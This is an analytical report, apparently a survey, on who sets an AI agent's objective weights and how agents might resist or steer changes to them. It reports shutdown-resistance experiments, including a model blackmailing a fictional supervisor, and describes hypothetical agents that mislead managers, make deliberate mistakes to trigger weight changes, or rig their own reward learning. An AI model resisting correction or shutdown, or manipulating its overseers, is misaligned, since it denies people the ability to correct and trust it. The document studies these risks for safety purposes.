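Many of the systems described so far don't anticipate changes to their weights. Pinterest's feed handles each request as a complete task, without modeling a future in which staff have changed α. The conditioned network in Minecart does look ahead, but its estimates assume that the present weights will last, so a coming change can't lower them. A program that picks among stored policies by their weighted totals makes no predictions about the person who sets the weights.

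A planning agent fits the premises if its model of the world includes its operators and its own future behaviour. Agents based on language models are harder to classify. One could read in an email that a revision is due, work out the consequences and use its tools to interfere. Whether such an agent ranks futures by any stable set of weights is less clear, since the drift experiments showed that the text an agent reads can shift its goal.

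*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the related argument that agents will resist being switched off. Staying switched on may help with many goals, but an agent usually has several goals at once, and one may be to respect what people want. Suppose the office agent counts overriding an instruction as a loss of 0.20. It then accepts the change to 0.3, because resisting would gain it only 0.13. It would still resist a revision that meant a loss of 0.25, because this kind of respect can be outweighed, like any other objective with a fixed weight.

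Thorstad's other objection is that a request to change gives the agent evidence about what it should be doing. If the agent treats 0.6 as its best estimate of what the company wants, the manager's decision is evidence that 0.3 is closer. At 0.3, D is worth 0.785 and B 0.675, so the agent has a reason to accept the change. Thorstad makes this point about agents that are about to cause a catastrophe, where an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something is wrong. A routine revision by a manager with commercial motives is much weaker evidence.

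Soares and colleagues had already considered agents that are uncertain about their goals, and they think such an agent would still resist changes to how it resolves that uncertainty. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, an office agent that infers the right weight from complaints would accept any weight the complaints suggested, but it might resist an instruction to stop using complaints.

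Mathematical versions of the argument also depend on their assumptions. Elliott Thornley proved that under six conditions an agent reliably tries to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed. Thorstad disputes the condition that the agent cares only about the results, and not about whether it has interfered with the button. An agent that cares about people's wishes would care about having defied a request. Other proofs count how many possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that such a count is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

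The argument is therefore a good reason to expect resistance from a planner with fixed weights and a detailed model of its operators. For other agents, developers can use it to decide what to test.

### Experiments with language models

Most of the experiments Thorstad reviews are about shutdown, a cruder intervention than a change of weights. In one, a Claude 4 model blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to switch it off. In another, thirteen models were solving a list of maths problems when they learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. Telling the models to allow shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of them, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told either why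 or exactly how to shut themselves down.

These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions. Resistance fell when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them, which would not be expected if they had been protecting their goals. In the experiments by Menon and colleagues, which are closer to a change of weights, some agents kept seeking profit after an operator had rewritten their goal. A habit picked up earlier in the job explains this behaviour at least as well as a wish to keep the old goal. All of these tests used simple tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how a more capable agent would respond to a revision it could foresee.

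### Steering the people who choose

An agent can also keep or obtain the weights it favours by influencing the person who sets them. The office agent could report its successes in detail and its risky steps in a footnote, so that the manager never thinks of lowering the task weight. Denying the agent access to its settings prevents it from blocking a change, but does nothing about misleading reports. Steering can also occur in an agent with no tendency to resist, because the incentive depends on how training scores the agent after a change:

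| New task weight | Policy followed | Total by the old weight, 0.6 | Total by the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | D | 0.62 | 0.785 |
| 0.6 (no change) | B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.65 | 0.875 |

An agent that judges the future by the old weight loses from either change, so it has a reason to prevent both. If its score instead always uses the current weight, it gains from either change. It would then do best with a manager who cares about little except finished work, because A scores almost perfectly by that standard.

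A conditioned policy usually has no incentive to influence its weights. If training draws the weights at random and the agent can't change them, trying to change them never earns any reward. In Minecart, the weights changed on a schedule that the cart couldn't affect. Fujitsu's robot sets its own weights, but the network that chooses them has a separate reward with fixed proportions. If that reward had used the chosen weights, the network could have raised its score by choosing whichever weights were easiest to satisfy.

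The incentive appears when the weights can change during the period over which the agent adds up its rewards, and the agent's actions affect the change. This could happen if a developer trained the office agent over many weeks while customers adjusted the weight. It could also happen without such training if the agent plans ahead and knows how its customers decide.

### Whose preferences should count

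In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of scoring the agent by some other set of preferences and found problems with all of them.

Their model extends the Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, to the state of the world, *s*. θ includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's action affects both the next state and the next θ. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. The office agent's problem is ambiguous if the manager's weight could be either 0.3 or 0.6, since D is best in one case and B in the other.

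In one example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores 100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, an agent that plans three or more steps ahead does best by exposing him.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
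|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | Rewards the agent for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Can lock in old preferences and leave the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | Rules out helping people improve on them, and can still permit unwanted influence |
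| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, with only the next step counting | Misses delayed harm and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could reach; each must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

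Scoring an agent by a person's initial preferences can be unsafe, even though the agent gains nothing if the person later changes their mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though this moves him away from the preferences it is serving. Scoring by a privileged set of preferences can fail in the same way.

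ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, also requires that no other acceptable policy dominates the chosen one across the person's possible preferences. It can make an agent too cautious, because a single improbable preference can rule out every useful policy. Suppose that for the office agent, inaction scores 0 on the task and 1 on caution. If the manager's weight on the task could be 0.3 or 0.6, policies C and D beat inaction at both weights, but B fails because it scores 0.675 at 0.3, where inaction scores 0.70. If the weight could also be 0.1, even D fails, scoring 0.895 there against 0.90 for inaction, and the agent may do nothing.

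Shortening the agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Suppose that persuading the manager to move from 0.6 to 0.9 first lowers the office agent's score by a total of 1, then raises it by 0.125 a day. The agent recovers the loss after eight days, so it will persuade the manager if it plans a month ahead but not if it plans only a week ahead. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's interest today but lowers their trust later, and an agent with a short horizon ignores the later loss.

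Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows people's preferences and how they change. This assumption strengthens their negative result, because better measurement would not remove the problem. They also note that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

### Compensating the agent for a change

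A designer can try to make the agent indifferent to the change instead of choosing whose preferences count. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as an agent that wants to keep any switch between two utility functions working but does not try to cause or prevent its use.

Soares and colleagues analysed a version of this method by Stuart Armstrong. The agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed a button, and acts again. Let U_N be its normal utility function and U_S the one it should follow after a press. Without a press it receives U_N, and after one it receives U_S + f, where

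f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action and E is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose pressing the button lowers the office agent's task weight from 0.6 to 0.3. The agent expects 0.75 without the change and 0.785 after it, measured by the new weight, so f = −0.035 and its total is 0.75 either way. It won't give up anything to prevent the change or to bring it about. After the change it still follows D, because f depends only on the earlier action and can't affect the later choice.

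One of the method's two known failures is that the agent has no reason to keep the switch working in anything it builds. Suppose it can delegate bookings to either of two helper programs, one that applies changes to the weights and one that ignores them but raises the present total by 0.001. The agent picks the second, however badly that program would behave after a change, because f makes up for the damage.

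The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose half of all weeks bring easy jobs and a total of 0.85, and the other half bring hard jobs and a total of 0.65. If the agent gets the manager to change the weight in every hard week, for example by making deliberate mistakes, only easy weeks pass without a change. The agent's compensation rises to match those weeks, so it expects 0.85 in every week instead of an average of 0.75.

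Soares and colleagues suggest that calculating f differently might fix the second failure, but they consider the first more fundamental. They also advise against just adding penalties for manipulation, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for methods that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent designed never to start that search.

### Learning weights the agent cannot influence

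Another approach is to let the agent learn the right weights, but only from facts it can't alter. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to learn, and uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover those facts.

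In one example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. The child asks the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 under both goals, since 9 is still better than 1. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either of them. It left the goal undecided and pursued the banking reward, for an expected score of 4.9. Its score was −0.1 under the goal it should have learned.

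An agent that can't change the odds of getting each goal can still manipulate when it gets them. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal remains equally likely, but the agent swaps them because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

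Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to follow the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write a goal of its own choosing. If the agent is instead told to follow the goal that someone *would have* written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

This remedy conflicts with the main reason for adjusting weights after deployment. A manager who had never used the office agent would not have seen the late bookings or the unnecessarily opened files, so the weight they would have written does not reflect anything learned from using it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. An uninfluenceable process suits a fixed goal that the agent must discover, and requires designers to define terms such as "asking" precisely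 in advance.

### Having no preference about the change

An agent that is indifferent between two futures values them exactly equally, so adding a bonus of 0.01 to one makes the agent choose it. But an agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between two futures and still have none after someone adds a small bonus to one of them.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) applies this idea to shutdown. The agent has preferences only between trajectories (sequences of events) of the same length, so it works well for however long it runs but has no preference for running longer. Thornley proves that this restriction, together with other conditions, makes the agent neutral about when people shut it down.

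Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained game-playing agents and language models in this way. Their reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while doing as well as it can at each length. The paper reports that in unfamiliar environments, the trained agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down.

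Thorstad objects that this neutrality wastes opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or lengthen the game and collect 100. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, even though nobody objects to a longer game. Neutrality also has a theoretical drawback. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, the independence axiom conflicts with another plausible rule, that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

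The equivalent for a change of weights would be an agent that prefers B to D while its weight is 0.6, prefers D to B while its weight is 0.3, and has no preference about which weight it has. Results on shutdown may not carry over to such an agent. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires preferences about tasks to be independent of preferences about shutdown. A change of weights can't meet such a condition, because its purpose is to change which tasks and methods the agent prefers.

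### Putting deference first

The remaining proposal, from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), ranks deference above the agent's other objectives. It gives the agent five scores, which cover, in order of priority, deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights far enough apart that lower-priority scores can't outweigh higher-priority ones.

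The deference score is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or shuts itself down. Acting alone therefore costs 2α₁. If task scores lie between −B and B, the most the agent could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task together is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The agent always waits if the cost is larger, which gives the condition

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

Real agents have to learn these scores, so Nayebi also bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible in a single step. Writing Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the margins by which the higher priorities win, the bound is

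(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

In a hypothetical case with margins of 1, 5 and 0.5 and both errors at 0.01, the failure probability is at most 16%. If the errors come from the learned scores, multiplying all five weights by ten would not lower this bound much, because it would also multiply the error in the total by ten.

The guarantee for longer jobs is much weaker than it looks. It requires every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The third margin is smaller than α₄, and M is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one step later would then count for less than a ninth of an immediate one, and an agent that plans a day's work is unlikely to discount future rewards that steeply.

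The deference score also favours asking before every action, so the manager would have to approve each step of the office agent's work. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people assumes an overseer who rejects any action likely to do more harm than good. A manager who approves hundreds of requests a day without reading them doesn't meet that assumption. Nayebi shows separately that a corrigible agent can be harmful on balance, and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible.

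The ranking also can't prevent someone from rewriting it. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate these priorities, although testers can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. Even with the ranking intact, the agent defers to whoever gives the approvals, including someone with no right to change the weights.

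## Who should set the weights: developer, deployer, user or others

An agent that defers to people still needs to know which people to defer to. Six parties could set the office agent's balance between finished work and caution: the developer, the company that deploys it, the employee who gives it tasks, a client whose files it handles, a public authority, or the agent itself. The same four questions apply to each of them:

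| | Does it know the local stakes? | Does it bear the costs of a bad choice? | Can others hold it to account? | Can its choice harm others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hardly | Partly, through lost customers and lawsuits | Yes, if someone can trace the fault to it | Yes, in every deployment at once |
| Deployer | Yes, for its own business | Partly; its clients bear the rest | Yes, through contracts and the law | Yes, clients and staff |
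| User | Yes, for the task at hand | For late or poor work, but less for leaked files | Mostly by an employer | Yes, if the setting affects anyone else |
| Affected third party | It knows the harm but not the task | Yes | Rarely | Yes, by blocking work that others need |
| Public authority | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, through elections and courts, but slowly | Yes, everyone under its rules |
| Agent | It has the details of the moment | No | No | Yes |

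All six can harm others, so knowing a task well doesn't entitle anyone to choose freely. The answers also depend on the setting, because some choices affect only the person who makes them.

### Developers and deployers

Developers see their models at work in thousands of companies, so they learn of rare failures that a single company might never see. They can test a balance among objectives before release, and a regulator who wants a safeguard would have far fewer developers than deployers to deal with. But a developer's mistake reaches every customer, and the right amount of caution for a hospital may be wrong for a travel agency.

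Some developers don't want to set all the weights themselves. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI says it prefers models that follow instructions within fixed limits. It could instead train them to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, but it would then be deciding moral questions for everybody.

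The case for letting the deployer set the weights is that it knows its own business, signs the contracts and answers to its clients if something goes wrong. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) adds that businesses that impose overly strict rules on their users will lose them to rivals. This argument holds for customers who can leave, but an employee has to use whichever agent the company has chosen, and a client whose data the agent leaks may never have known that it was there. Competition can even favor riskier settings if paying customers want speed and other people bear the risk.

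A deployer may also have less control than its contract suggests. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied which recommendations a company can get from a model once the developer has aligned it, that is, trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, one of which fits the aims that developers publish for their models. In one dilemma, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or it can stop and look for the source, which is the option that fits the developers' aims.

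Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the cautious option at least half the time without pressure and less than half the time with it.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
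|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The models differed most over the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed its answer under pressure in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Neither model ever reversed its answer on physical safety or honesty. A company's choice of supplier therefore also affects which of the company's priorities the model will act on. Park had planned to include Google's Gemini but dropped it because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas.

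Park's theory treats alignment as a limit on how far a model's behaviour can move from its default. If the model chooses the cautious option with probability *p* by default, then reversing it requires a movement of at least

−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

in nats. This is 0.51 for a default of 0.90, 1.61 for 0.99 and 2.76 for 0.999, so a strong default is much harder to reverse than a moderate one. A deployer can measure *p* by asking the same question many times. It can't measure how much movement the developer's training allows, so the formula shows only what a reversal would require.

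A second experiment looked at whose interests the models put first. The two Llama versions ranked shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability in eight decisions, 50 times each. Shareholders came first in 69% of rankings before alignment and 28% after, while customers went from 8% to 42%. Alignment changed the models' priorities but left them almost as unequal. On a scale where complete balance scores 0 and always giving the same ranking scores 0.4, the imbalance fell from 0.316 to 0.300.

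Park's conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem goes beyond what the experiments show. The prompts were deliberately simple, and none gave the model the company's own written priorities. The ranking experiment measured only the model's defaults and didn't try to change them. By Park's formula for balance, the aligned Llama would need to move at least about 0.045 nats to have exactly equal priorities, much less than the average of 0.58 nats it took to reverse one of its choices. The 0.045 figure is only a lower bound, but it gives no reason to think that other priorities are unattainable.

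The comparison between the two Llama versions probably also exaggerates the effect of alignment. The unaligned model's answers were close to random. In the ten dilemmas where it favoured caution, it did so 58% of the time on average, which is barely more than one standard error above half with 50 answers. Some of its 20 reversals would therefore have happened by chance, even without pressure. Customers should also want some rigidity, since a model that approves of contaminated food as soon as someone mentions bankruptcy is not giving useful advice.

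Park also suggests that managers may hand contested decisions to a model because its fixed priorities spare them an argument. The developer's defaults would then settle disputes that the company used to settle itself. This is speculation, but a company could check by asking who last disagreed with the agent's recommendation and what happened.

### Users

Users know what they need from a task and notice a bad result quickly. OpenAI lets users easily override as many of its rules as possible, to avoid being paternalistic. Whether users want to choose between values, and how they do so, is partly an empirical question.

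In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit discussion of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They collected about 1.1 million posts and comments from the end of January to late April 2026. A language model picked out first-person accounts and labelled each with the value at stake, the part of the agent concerned and whether the user's experience had supported the value. This left 73,093 posts.

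Autonomy and dependability were the most common values, at about 20% each, followed by affordability at 14%. Most of the values people raised were tied to limits they had set before the agent started work. For example, 47% of posts about what the agent may reach concerned access to files, accounts and networks, compared with 8% of all posts. One user put the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't see their files. Another had a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". These users decided what the agent could touch and when it had to stop, without stating how much weight privacy should have against finished work.

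Ma and colleagues distinguish three forms of oversight that people often lump together. A gate is a limit that the user sets once, a record lets the user check the work afterwards, and a request interrupts a run to ask for a decision. Users were mostly content with gates and records, but they complained about requests for things they had already approved. On one computer without a screen, the approval windows never appeared. This suggests that users of the office agent will lower the weight on caution to stop pointless questions, when they could also stop them by approving a whole class of safe actions in advance.

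The study also offers some evidence that users worry less about the agent's reach, its reviewability and who can use it at all. Values concerning these made up 28% of posts, and the rest were about whether the agent worked, what it could do alone and what it cost. In 56% of the posts about reach, users described the value as unsupported, often because of access they had granted, before any harm had happened.

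These figures describe posts, and one person may have written many of them. People who write about a new agent on Reddit are probably keener on it than most employees who have to use one. The language model's labels matched those of human coders at least 90% of the time, but agreement was lower for rare categories, and the coders had seen the model's labels before choosing their own. Some contrasts also partly reflect what people choose to post about. Users had their values met in only 11% of posts about exposure to risk, but people seldom write about a risk they are happy with. Most importantly, the posts record what users wanted for themselves, so they can't show whether users choose well for a colleague or client who bears the consequences.

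### The dispute over ethics settings in cars

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this last problem for self-driving cars. Suppose a child falls into the road at the entrance to a narrow tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Jason Millar, who devised this case, argued in *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics* (2014) that the passenger should decide in advance. He compared the choice to end-of-life care. Doctors act paternalistically when they decide on treatment without asking the patient, and in his view engineers do the same when they decide for the passenger.

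Patrick Lin had taken the opposite position the same year in *Here's a Terrible Idea: Robot Cars With Adjustable Ethics Settings*. He argued that a setting burdens customers with a terrible decision and doesn't clearly free the manufacturer from blame, since the manufacturer chose to offer the options. It also changes the moral character of a crash, because the customer has decided beforehand whom to endanger instead of reacting in panic. Millar's comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a patient who refuses treatment doesn't endanger strangers.

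In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor describe in detail a setting that lets passengers choose how a self-driving car weighs their lives against other people's. It runs from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. Suppose swerving carries a 30% risk of killing the passenger, and going straight a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian. If the knob gives the passenger's life a weight of *w* and the pedestrian's a weight of 1 − *w*, the car swerves when 0.3*w* < 0.5(1 − *w*), or when *w* is below 0.625. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor point out that the law often excuses people who save themselves in an emergency, but that this excuse fits a manufacturer's advance programming badly. Letting the passenger choose would bring the legal position closer to that of a human driver.

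Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller replied in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that free choice could leave even selfish drivers worse off. An invented example with two drivers shows how. Each cell gives Driver 1's risk of serious injury first, in arbitrary units:

| | Driver 2 impartial | Driver 2 self-protecting |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 impartial | 2 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
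| Driver 1 self-protecting | 1 and 5 | 4 and 4 |

Choosing self-protection lowers Driver 1's risk from 2 to 1 if Driver 2 is impartial, and from 5 to 4 if Driver 2 is self-protecting. The same is true for Driver 2, so both choose self-protection and face a risk of 4, twice what they would face if both were impartial. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither driver can lower their risk by changing only their own setting. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting that minimises everyone's risk would be in every driver's interest.

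The result also holds with many drivers. If a share *q* of the others are self-protecting, an impartial driver's average risk is 2 + 3q and a self-protecting driver's is 1 + 3q. Self-protection always lowers a driver's own risk by one unit, but once more than a third of the others choose it, even self-protecting drivers are worse off than if everyone were impartial.

Several assumptions produce this outcome, and each can fail:

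- Self-protection has to move risk onto others. If it mainly meant braking earlier, it could lower both drivers' risks and nobody would need to forbid it.
- The drivers have to care little about each other. With these numbers, a driver who counts the other's risk at more than a third of their own prefers the impartial setting whatever the other does.
- Self-protection has to be free of charge. If it raised the insurance premium by more than one unit of risk is worth to the driver, the driver would choose impartiality.
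- Everybody at risk has to have a setting. Pedestrians don't, so drivers who only shift risk onto pedestrians may all gain from self-protection. A mandatory setting would then need a different defence, such as fairness or the fact that most drivers sometimes walk.

The second and third assumptions also suggest remedies short of a mandate. An authority could let drivers keep the choice but tax the self-protecting setting or make them pay for the extra harm. That requires measuring the extra harm, which is difficult for rare crashes.

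Office agents can create the same problem. If each department tells its agent to reserve three meeting rooms in case one falls through, every department has trouble finding a room. A department that reserves fewer rooms on its own only hurts itself, so the company has to set a common limit. But this argument doesn't apply to settings that affect only the person who chooses them, such as the length of an employee's summaries.

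### Third parties and public authorities

Clients and pedestrians suffer harms they haven't agreed to, which gives them a strong claim to a say, but how they should exercise it is less clear. A company can't identify everyone its agent might affect, and giving each of them a veto would stop nearly all its work. Their interests also conflict.

McGregor (2022), in *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*, describes a simulation of forest fire management in which optimising for home owners led to putting out every fire, while optimising for naturalists led to letting every fire burn. Collecting more data would not settle which group the forest service should serve. McGregor calls this a political question that needs a political process.

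Even people included in that process may not be able to express what they want in a form the agent can use. Interests have to be given to a learning agent as a reward function, and McGregor notes that most stakeholders don't know the mathematical form of theirs. A home owner may care about smoke, the view and the price of insurance without knowing how many points to deduct for a smoky day. The software McGregor proposes lets people change the rewards and see what happens to the simulated forest under the new optimal policy, so they can work out what they want from the consequences.

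In another case, judges had to divide a $5 million prize among AI projects according to how much good they did. More than 30 reviewers ranked the entries, and a program calculated the order that conflicted least with their rankings. A smaller panel then moved entries up or down while the program showed how much disagreement each move caused. The panel advanced most, but not all, of the teams the program had selected. The case shows that people can negotiate over results without first agreeing on a formula.

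McGregor's point is sometimes a convenient excuse for leaving decisions to experts. But most managers can't state their interests as reward functions either, and nobody concludes that they should have no say. OpenClaw's users expressed theirs through spending limits and lists of forbidden files. A homeowner could likewise ask for at most five smoky days a year, which engineers can treat as a hard limit. The software is also biased, because whoever builds it decides which interests get a control. If the simulation doesn't include wildlife, a naturalist can't ask for more of it. McGregor accepts that an interface doesn't settle who has the power to decide.

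A public authority can settle that, and it is the only candidate that can bind all drivers or all companies at once. It can also represent people who won't hear about the agent until it harms them. But it knows the least about any particular task, it moves slowly, and a mistaken rule applies everywhere. Where people reasonably disagree, a government that prescribes one ethical view to everyone can be accused of paternalism, just as Millar's engineers can. These weaknesses matter less for a minimum standard, such as a limit on how much risk a car may shift onto pedestrians, than for a complete set of weights.

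### The agent itself

The last candidate is the agent itself, which is often the only one present. An agent that has read every message in a thread may know more about the urgency of a request than the manager who set its weights last month, and it can decide in a second. The Fujitsu robot adjusted its own weights for this reason, but its engineers had fixed the reward that defined a good adjustment.

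An agent can't pay compensation or lose a career, and the people it harms get nothing from its retraining. A further objection, from OpenAI, is that greater intelligence often helps with questions that have a correct answer, as in mathematics, but doesn't by itself determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", people would have no written boundary to debate and the model would decide every such trade-off. OpenAI therefore treats the benefit of humanity as the company's goal, and doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously.

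One can accept this and still leave the agent a good deal of discretion. No rulebook can list every folder that the office agent shouldn't delete. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It hopes that Claude will have good values of its own and weigh considerations as a whole, but asks it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training may have given it mistaken values that went unnoticed. That is a reason to let an agent apply a balance to new cases while people keep the power to correct the balance.

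### Layers of authority

No single party should set all the weights, so developers have begun to divide the choice into layers. The developer sets outer bounds, the deployer chooses within them, and the user chooses within what the deployer leaves open. Each party then decides what it knows most about, and none can remove a protection fixed by a party above it.

Bounds on a weight may leave less choice than they appear to. If the company lets its employees pick any task weight from 0.5 to 0.75, the office agent follows policy B whichever weight they pick. The company would give them a real choice if it set a minimum level of caution and let them choose by name among the policies that meet it.

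The Model Spec has five levels of authority. OpenAI writes the root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, and the system rules, which it can vary by product or by the user's age. The third level is instructions from the "developer", OpenAI's word for businesses that build on its models, which this report calls deployers. The user's instructions come fourth, and guidelines, which are defaults that even the context can override, come last. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this order.

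Suppose the office agent runs on an OpenAI model, and the setting in question is how often it asks before editing a file:

| Source | What it contributes | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Root rules | Prohibitions on catastrophic or physical harm, lawbreaking and undermining the order of authority | No permission to edit without asking extends to an edit that these rules forbid |
| OpenAI's guidance for agents | Stay within the agreed scope and prefer steps that people can reverse | It edits a copy where it can, if nobody has given other instructions |
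| The company | "Always ask before editing a client's file" | It asks each time |
| An employee | "Stop asking me about edits" | It stops asking about internal files, but still asks about clients' files |
| A line inside a file | "No approval needed" | None, because quoted text has no authority |

The last row protects the company against instructions that an attacker hides in a document, but it also applies to people with a legitimate interest. If a client emails the agent asking it to be more careful with their records, the agent treats the email only as information, unless the company or the employee has told it to act on such requests. Third parties have no level in this scheme, so they depend on the fixed rules and on the goodwill of people who do.

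OpenAI also varies how explicitly someone has to ask for a change. A user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Defaults on truthfulness and objectivity can be changed only by an explicit instruction, so that they don't drift unnoticed. An office agent could use the same distinction. A hurried tone might justify a shorter report but shouldn't count as permission to skip approval for a client's file.

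Anthropic's constitution has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then "operators" (the deployers), then users. The company's rule about clients' files would bind the employee here too. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. For instance, if the company forbids a task, Claude should still tell the employee that it can't help, so they can look elsewhere. A few hard constraints hold whatever anyone says. Apart from those, higher priorities usually, but not always, prevail over lower ones, which avoids the extreme results of a lexicographic order but makes the outcome harder to predict. The constitution also asks Claude to consider the interests of people who can't give it instructions, so the client's interests would carry some weight even if no rule mentioned them.

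Published rules are easier to criticise than hidden ones, but they describe how the developer intends a model to behave, which may not be how it behaves. OpenAI says that its models in use don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that the public version may leave out some details. A deployer who relies on a particular layer should test it, as Park did with the defaults.

A different objection is that whoever holds the highest level can change all the rules below it, as thezvi observed of an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI has since moved the root rules above its own system messages, so it can't override them within a single conversation, but it can still rewrite the spec. Its staff can propose changes and the public can comment, but people inside the company approve the final text.

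An upper layer can also change the effect of a lower one's choice without changing any rule. ChatGPT's users can choose how long a model thinks before it answers, which trades speed against quality, but OpenAI sets the amount of thinking at each level. On 10 January 2026, it reduced thinking time at the two faster levels for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred quicker answers. According to OpenAI, the same update also reduced the "Extended" level by mistake, and the company restored it on 4 February. For those 25 days, users who had selected "Extended" got less thinking than before, although the setting's name was the same.

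## Combining the wishes of several parties

Layers of authority settle who prevails when a company and its employee disagree. They don't help when parties on the same level disagree, or when a company wants to take account of people who have no level at all. Suppose two employees use the office agent, and each would put a weight of 0.9 on the task. A client whose files it handles would put a weight of only 0.1 on it. If each person values a policy by their own weighted sum, the policies compare as follows:

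| Policy | Each user | Client | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
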